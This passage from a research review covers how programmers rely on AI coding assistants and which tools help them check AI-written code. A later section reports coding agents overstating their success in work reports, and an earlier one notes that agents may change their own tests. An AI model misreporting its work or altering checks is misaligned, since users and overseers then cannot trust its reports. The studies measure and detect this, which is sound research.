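- **People who understand less catch fewer faults.** They should accept more wrong code, and not merely do worse on a quiz.
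- **People who can't judge the code delegate more.** They might instead become suspicious, slow down or learn what they are missing, and any of these would break the cycle.

Even if all three predictions are right, reliance could still level off. Suppose every extra 10 percentage points of code accepted unread leads to 5 more on the next project. If deadlines add 10 points on every project, the total increase levels off at 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points. The share would keep rising until programmers read nothing only if 10 extra points led to 10 or more on the next project.

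### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 programmers were given two short tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. All of them could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete answer on request. The researchers asked participants to work as fast as they could within 35 minutes, then gave them a quiz to complete without AI.

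People with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and people without it about 65% (p = 0.01). The gap was 4.15 of 27 points, or about 15%, although the paper and Anthropic's own summary give it as 17%. The assistant saved only about two minutes (23 minutes versus 25), which could be chance (p = 0.391). This comparison slightly understates the assistant's benefit, because four people without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished.

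The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. The researchers hadn't planned this breakdown, but they have a plausible explanation for it. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them was practice for the quiz.

Some ways of using the assistant went with much better scores than others:

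| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 | 35% |
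| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as people who worked without AI, and the other twelve averaged 33%. So using an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning. But participants chose how to use it, and someone who already understands the subject can ask better questions. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it, so time spent with the code didn't seem to be what mattered.

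### Understanding one's own program

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether 54 computer science students understood a program they had just built, a variant of noughts and crosses played on a 5 × 5 board with two symbols per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

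Students with the agent met more of the requirements and finished sooner. They then did worse on questions about their own code:

| Question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your program? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

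Averaged over the four kinds of question, the scores were about 67% and 84%. Students with the agent did little better at picking out their own snippets than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. But people can find a fault without recognising their own wording. Predicting what a change would do is closer to checking, and the groups were almost equal at that. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, though a quarter of the answers were wrong, so a difference could still have shown up. The study was also small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference.

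Next, the students had 20 minutes to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent now scored only about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from a better program raised their scores by about 18 points, but understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. Other differences added about 6.

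Those separate figures are less certain than the total because students were randomly assigned the agent, but their understanding of their code was not randomly assigned. The students with the agent lost most of a head start but didn't end up behind, which is a milder result than the cycle might suggest. The task measured only whether they could extend a program, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a fault in one.

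Students who knew little about web development used the agent to produce first versions as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their own versions less well. An employer who sees only the finished program therefore can't tell whether the person who made it could check the next one.

The students could judge fairly well how much they understood their programs, and those with the agent still preferred it. One rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Seven students accepted changes file by file at least once, and they averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. The six who at some point let changes through by just sending another prompt averaged 62%. But the file-by-file reviewers also knew more to begin with, and even their average was below the chatbot group's.

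Both experiments are good evidence that delegating leaves people understanding less. The evidence that this makes them miss more faults is less direct. It rests on the debugging questions and on results such as those of Dissanayake and colleagues, in which beginners repaired far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers.

### When students got stuck

Sessions of an hour or two are too short to show whether people who understand less go on to rely more. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students through a semester-long project at the University of Victoria. Teams built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. Twenty of the students had never done web development. Afterwards, students from eight of the 16 teams discussed the project in four focus groups.

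Some students described using AI to get an unfamiliar system running before a deadline, ending up with code they couldn't follow, and turning to AI again when it broke. "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did," one said. When the moderator asked what they did with an answer they couldn't check, one student reported trying to keep going, another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded.

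Others who doubted one model's answer asked a second model. One person got much the same answer. Another person's database request kept failing because a time was in the wrong format, and the second model found the cause at once.

Asking another model can be a way to verify code. It helped the student with the database request, who could run the request and see whether it worked. But people have no reason to ask about a defect they haven't noticed, and if two models disagree about such a defect, someone who doesn't understand the code has little basis for choosing between them. The student got a working program but hadn't been able to work out the fault alone, and might well need the second model again next time.

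Loss of interest may also keep the cycle going. Several students said they felt no pride in the project or didn't think of it as their own work, which gave them little reason to learn how it worked.

But some students came to rely on AI less or felt more in control when using it. One team accepted everything the AI produced until its project "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching videos about the framework they were using, and used AI more sparingly afterwards. One student relied on AI less after the teachers reduced the workload, because there was time to look things up. Another still relied on it heavily but felt more in control after limiting each chat to a single problem.

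The students were recalling their experiences in front of teammates, and Cassee and colleagues didn't try to count how many went through the cycle. Tight deadlines and unfamiliar tools could also make students depend on AI without any cycle. If the cycle were strong, heavy reliance should continue after the pressure that started it ends, but it didn't continue for some of these students.

### Professionals and faster work

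A professional working on a familiar system already has much of the knowledge these students lacked. Both experiments tested people on something new, so they show that AI can keep people from learning it, but not that AI weakens skills they already have. Still, professionals often have to learn new libraries. Most of Shen and Tamkin's participants were professional or freelance developers, and those who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

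*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey, compared programming with and without AI. Respondents said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs. Understanding their code less may do little harm, or they may be missing bugs without knowing it.

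In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but argues that faster work may make up for it. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task has to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. In the trial, people with the assistant worked only about 9% faster. Goedecke points out that half of them spent time retyping the assistant's code, and that the rest were 25% faster than people without AI.

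Agents make retyping code unnecessary, so the gain in speed may now be larger. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that need less of their involvement. Completing more tasks may not teach people the same things. Someone who accepts the code for ten features without reading it may learn what many parts of a product do without learning why any of them fails.

### Doing without reading the code

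Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Today few read the instructions a compiler produces from their code, and reading every line an agent writes may come to matter just as little. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) makes this comparison but also describes its limits. Unlike a compiler, an agent has to guess what an incomplete request means, and it may change its own tests.

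In one case, a woman without formal software training used agents to build a system for a healthcare practice, including scheduling and payroll. She tried changes on a private copy before approving them, rather than relying on reading the code, and kept the agents away from live data. To see whether a test worked, she had the fault it was meant to catch recreated.

Trying the software was a good way to check anything she could see, but problems arose where she depended on automatic reports. Some monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had run, but not that they had produced a usable backup. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks never ran and the other 80 passed, such a report would show 100%.

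One case can't show how common these failures are, and better agents may write better monitors. Still, she could manage without understanding each line, but she had to understand what each check had examined, and she wouldn't have learned that by accepting reports unread.

### What a longer study would have to measure

Shen and Tamkin call for studies that follow people for longer, including new employees at a real company. To test the cycle, researchers would have to measure the same people every few weeks on how much they accept without checking, how well they understand it and what share of wrong results they accept. They would need to plant faults of similar difficulty throughout, because the AI models and the mistakes they make will change during the study. They could then estimate whether reliance settles at some level or keeps rising.

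Participants should also check code from projects they have never seen. If they get worse only on their own projects, they have probably lost track of those programs. If they get worse on both, their general skill may be declining. A test before the study begins would separate people who have lost a skill from people who never had it.

Repeated measurements alone can't establish cause and effect, because a difficult project could both lower understanding and increase reliance. To test for cause, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants a guided tour of the code an agent has written for them. If the cycle is real, those participants should catch more faults in the agent's next change and later delegate less than the others.

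Another advantage of this design is that nobody has to give up AI. In an early pilot for the Trio trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in another pilot with stricter warnings. Over several months, even more might use it.

Finally, researchers would have to measure how much work people finish and how many faults reach users. If agents improve quickly enough, a team could understand its code less well each year and still release safer software.

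## Which changes to tools and practice lead to more checking and comparison?

Remedies have to match the reason people accept the first result. A salon owner may know that AI makes mistakes and still never think to test a booking app by booking the same slot from two phones. Another warning wouldn't help this owner, but a tool that suggests the test might. If checking takes too long, a tool can make it quicker, and if people don't know where to look, it can show them. People who stay close to the first design may need to make some choices before they see it, or to see several designs together. Each of these remedies takes time or attention, so users also have to be willing to put up with it.

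### Showing what the code does

Programmers usually see what happens inside a program by adding lines that print values, running the program and matching the output to the code. A live display does this for them by showing the values next to each line and updating them after every edit. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues gave eight of 17 programmers such a display and the other nine a Run button. Everyone got five AI suggestions and ten minutes for each of two tasks.

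One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five suggestions was right. Three of the nine people without the display submitted a wrong program without noticing. One of them never ran it, and another relied on an incorrect comment in the code that ties were settled alphabetically. On the other task, three people without the display ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked. Nobody with the display had either problem.

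On each task, three people without the display failed and none with it did, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.206). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the count combines accepting a wrong program with running out of time.

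The display also made suggestions easier to compare. Four people without it found them hard to tell apart, and one said they were "all almost the same thing". Two people with the display said it helped them choose. One Copilot user had wished for this kind of help when trying to work out how ten suggestions differed.

People with the display didn't take significantly longer, and they found one of the tasks less demanding. But a live display shows only what happens with the inputs somebody has chosen. If the salon owner enters one customer at a time, every value will look right. The programs in the experiment were also short, and nobody could watch all the values in a complete booking system.

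### Asking about examples

A tool can also choose the inputs. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduces TiCoder, which generates several programs and tests, asks the user whether a test is right, and discards every program that contradicts the answer. For the salon, the question might be, "Anna has a customer from 10:00 to 10:30. Can someone else book her at 10:30?" The owner could answer without reading any code.

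TiCoder first shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. It scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. If two programs pass and three fail, the test scores 2/3. If all five pass, it scores 0, because confirming the test wouldn't rule out any of them.

Fifteen programmers tried to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from a standard set of programming problems. Each participant did one task with a plain list, one where they said whether two tests were right, and one where they supplied the expected results themselves:

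| | Plain list | Judged the tests | Supplied the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, as are both reductions in workload. The other accuracy difference from the plain list and the differences in time could be due to chance. Having fewer programs to read explains only part of the improvement, because discarding one or two wrong programs raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to at most 33%.

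The main danger is that a user's wrong answer discards the correct program. In one task, people had to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might not have caught the mistake if the tool had suggested 3. Yes-or-no questions are easier to answer, but they also make it easier to go along with the AI. The researchers recommend letting people skip questions they are unsure about.

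They also simulated a user who always answered correctly. On one set of short problems, GPT-4's first choice was right 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one question, and 84% after five. Real users make mistakes, so they would gain less, but an impatient user could still get most of the benefit by answering one question.

### Pointing to the doubtful parts

A user who has time to check only part of a program needs to know which part. Language models write code in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token, so an obvious idea is to highlight the tokens the model found improbable. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this with highlighting the tokens that programmers were likely to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three faulty programs by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with up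 to ten minutes for each:

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens didn't help. A variable can have many good names, so the one a model picks may be improbable without being wrong. A model can also give a high probability to a mistake. Highlighting tokens likely to be edited saved time compared with highlighting improbable ones, but the saving compared with no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

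The experiment also made highlighting likely edits look more useful than it would be in a real tool. The researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same programs and highlighted what at least four out of six had changed, so the highlights were close to an answer key. A real tool would have to predict the edits without seeing anyone's corrections.

Even good highlights may make people less careful with the rest of the code. In one program, the only highlight was on an unnecessary zero. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Of the 9 people with this highlight, 3 missed the remaining fault, compared with 2 of the 11 without highlights. Those 3 submitted sooner on average (6.8 minutes against 7.5), so they may have treated the highlight as a complete list of faults.

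Highlighting would do little for the salon, because the double-booking fault may be a missing rule, and a tool can't highlight code that isn't there. A general reminder can cover missing code. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure code from ChatGPT. However, the researchers had manipulated ChatGPT's answers, and many developers still trusted insecure suggestions.

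### Making people stop and think

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that makes people think when they would otherwise act out of habit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests several for code. Reviewers might have to write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, name the fault they expect before seeing the test results, or give evidence before accepting a risky change.

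Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing with 199 people in 2021, in a task that didn't involve programming. It reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch when people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The "Assumptions" version reduced overreliance most without increasing mental load, but users thought the "WhatIf" version was more helpful. A toolmaker that keeps whichever feature gets the best ratings could therefore drop the one that reduces overreliance most.

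*Do Not Copy/Paste* (2026) describes a small pilot with a cruder obstacle, special characters that cause trouble when people paste AI-written code into their work. People who faced it reported less direct copying, more editing and a better understanding of the code, with little frustration. They also needed more attempts to submit a working answer, perhaps partly because they had to fix the problems the characters caused. This obstacle wouldn't affect people who use coding agents, since agents write directly into the files.

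Adding the same delay to every decision wastes much of the user's time. Suppose an agent asks for 40 approvals a day and only four are risky. A one-minute pause for each takes 40 minutes. Spending that time on the risky ones would allow ten minutes for each, enough for a proper test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also argues against uniform delays and suggests trying delays where there are signs of risk, such as a very large change. It warns that adding a step without moving an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases.

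### Deciding before the code exists

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that has users make design decisions before it writes the program. The user types a goal, and Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about how the program should behave, five at a time. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to relevant existing code. For the salon, Aporia might ask whether customers should propose a time and wait for confirmation. The answers go into a list that the user can edit, and Aporia writes tests for each one. It writes the program only when the user presses a button.

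This could help with two of the suspected causes. Programmers get questions about some of the choices the tool would otherwise make by default, and they see other options before they have a finished page to become attached to.

Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another, with 25 minutes for each. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were to add features, such as rules about who can see what, to a website that manages conference papers. Afterwards, participants described the rules from memory, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code.

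When people used Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted their code, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. The researchers' statistical model gives a 79% reduction, but these averages imply about 61%. Since people described about 11 rules each, the difference is less than one rule per person. But one wrong rule can matter a great deal. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when in fact they could open the papers.

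People also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine of the 14 said it raised points they hadn't considered. They didn't report a significantly different workload.

In the survey after each task, seven people began to have doubts when asked to describe what they had built with Claude Code, and one said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." The researchers saw no such doubts after people used Aporia. An ordinary agent might therefore provide some of the same benefit by asking users to describe the program's rules before they accept it.

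But the questions didn't always make people think. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always use the tests either tool wrote, and people mainly checked the website by hand with both tools.

Some participants also found Aporia too rigid. Three had trouble changing direction partway through, and two preferred the smoother flow of an ordinary agent. Many said they would use Aporia for critical work or when they weren't sure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits or clear goals. That seems sensible, since a small edit such as changing a background colour doesn't need several questions first.

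The study measured whether people knew what their programs did, not whether the rules were good or the programs had fewer faults overall. A language model writes Aporia's questions, and they may never cover what happens when two customers book at once. Kasibatla and colleagues mention newer work that derives multiple-choice questions by formal methods and uses a language model only to word them. That should reduce the number of questions based on mistakes about the code.

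### Putting alternatives in front of people

Aporia users answer questions about one choice at a time. *DynEx* (Ma, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) instead had people explore whole designs before any code existed. The tool suggests who an application is for, what method it should use and how people should interact with it. The user can accept, edit or regenerate each suggestion, first as a short idea and then in detail. DynEx then builds the program in steps, and the user tests each one.

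Ten programmers spent 30 minutes making a prototype with DynEx and 30 minutes making one with Claude Artifact, an ordinary chat tool with a preview. They rated the two tools from 1 to 7:

| | Claude Artifact | DynEx |
|---|---|---|
| Could explore different ideas | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Could develop their own idea | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Complexity of the prototype | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Code matched the idea | 5.2 | 5.5 |

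Only the last difference could easily be due to chance. One participant planned a restaurant app with an ordinary feed of reviews, then used DynEx to make one where people swipe through cards, which she liked better. A remedy for fixation should help people move from their first idea to one they prefer, and she did so before she had a finished program to give up.

However, the ratings don't show that the software was better. No independent judges scored the prototypes, and complexity isn't always an advantage, since a salon might be better off with a simple page. DynEx filled its prototypes with realistic sample data, which made them more convincing regardless of how much people had explored. The participants had also seen a presentation about the value of exploring designs, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to find.

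DynEx also required more reading and waiting. One participant called the ordinary chat tool "effortless" because it didn't force them to explore. People who like a tool for that reason may not choose one that makes them consider alternatives.

Too many choices can also be a problem. Pail, a tool that Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues presented in 2025, prompts users with design questions, tracks requirements and points out decisions the model made without the user's input. Kasibatla and colleagues say that Pail spreads this across four views and that users struggled with the amount of information. They also describe HILDE, which highlights important decisions in the code and lets users explore alternatives to each. This is a better use of highlighting than marking improbable words, because it shows users what else the code could do.

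Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people who saw several, possibly inconsistent, AI outputs understood the material better and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. The inconsistencies made the model's limits visible. Similarly, differences between two booking pages can show the owner what to test. However, the people in this experiment were judging information rather than choosing software.

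### Letting AI check the work

All these remedies require effort from the user. Many companies are instead giving some of the checking to AI. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 47% worked at organisations that rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in showing that people can't keep up with code review themselves.

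AI review hasn't replaced human review in most of these organisations. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail.

Most respondents (74%) said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects against false alarms, but not against faults the tool misses. Only 22% said their organisations track faults that get past review and reach users, so most have little evidence of how much their reviewers miss. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review. It at least ties the amount of checking to past results. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review,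 a person checks that engineer's work until their record improves.

Agents also report on their own work. In one case, an agent said it had made sure a program's database tables would exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent found that its new code was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. An unsupported claim can turn out to be true, and a false one may concern something minor, such as a miscounted list of tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how many programs were faulty.

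The researchers studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the finished work to the wrong place. Claims that users don't challenge may follow a different pattern.

Dealing with such a claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. Half the cases took less than six minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking.

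Yang and colleagues then tested whether AI could catch the problem. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work behind it, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. A checker that used the same model but was given a list of the common kinds of false claims found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. So a list of common errors can greatly improve a check without a better model. But this checker only compares a report with the record, so if an agent never tests two simultaneous bookings and truthfully lists the tests it ran, its report will pass.

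### A practice that relied on agents for review

Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman without software training who built a healthcare system with agents. She also relied on several kinds of AI review. An agent that hadn't seen the coding agent's conversation reviewed each change before she tried it, and she could also ask new agents for wider audits.

For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies. Each gave a recommendation with its reasons and risks, without access to the others' answers. This is one of the few examples of someone without software training regularly comparing alternatives, and she only needed written recommendations, not several finished programs.

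Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security risks and rules. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), though nobody had used those lists to design them. That is encouraging for someone without training, but covering an item doesn't prove that the check works, and the other 15 items had no check.

Adding automation also caused new problems. One monitor wrongly flagged long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice. The reviewing agents used models from the same family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same mistakes.

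These reviews let her concentrate on approving plans and deciding what to release. But the case has no comparison project without the reviews, so it can't show how many faults they prevented.

### What has been tested with current agents

The evidence for quicker checks and highlights comes from studies of 2022 and 2023 models that wrote short pieces of code. DynEx used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could produce only about 450 lines. These tools may still work with newer models, since people find hidden faults hard to notice whichever model wrote the code. But an agent that changes 30 files may produce too many values to display and too many decisions to ask the programmer about.

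Aporia has the strongest test with a recent agent, because the same people used both it and an ordinary agent running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced that one, but they still have to fill in whatever the user leaves out. The checker for agents' reports used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but the researchers tested it on stored sessions, so it isn't known whether people would act on its alarms. The healthcare project used agents in real work for months, but without a comparison.

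None of these tests shows that a remedy helps people working with current agents catch more silent defects or choose better software. Researchers could test this by combining Aporia with the planted faults that Dissanayake and colleagues used. One group would answer questions about refunds and back-to-back classes before the agent wrote any code, a second would answer them afterwards, and a third would get no questions. If the first two groups found the same number of faults, toolmakers could leave the questions until the end, when they interrupt people least.
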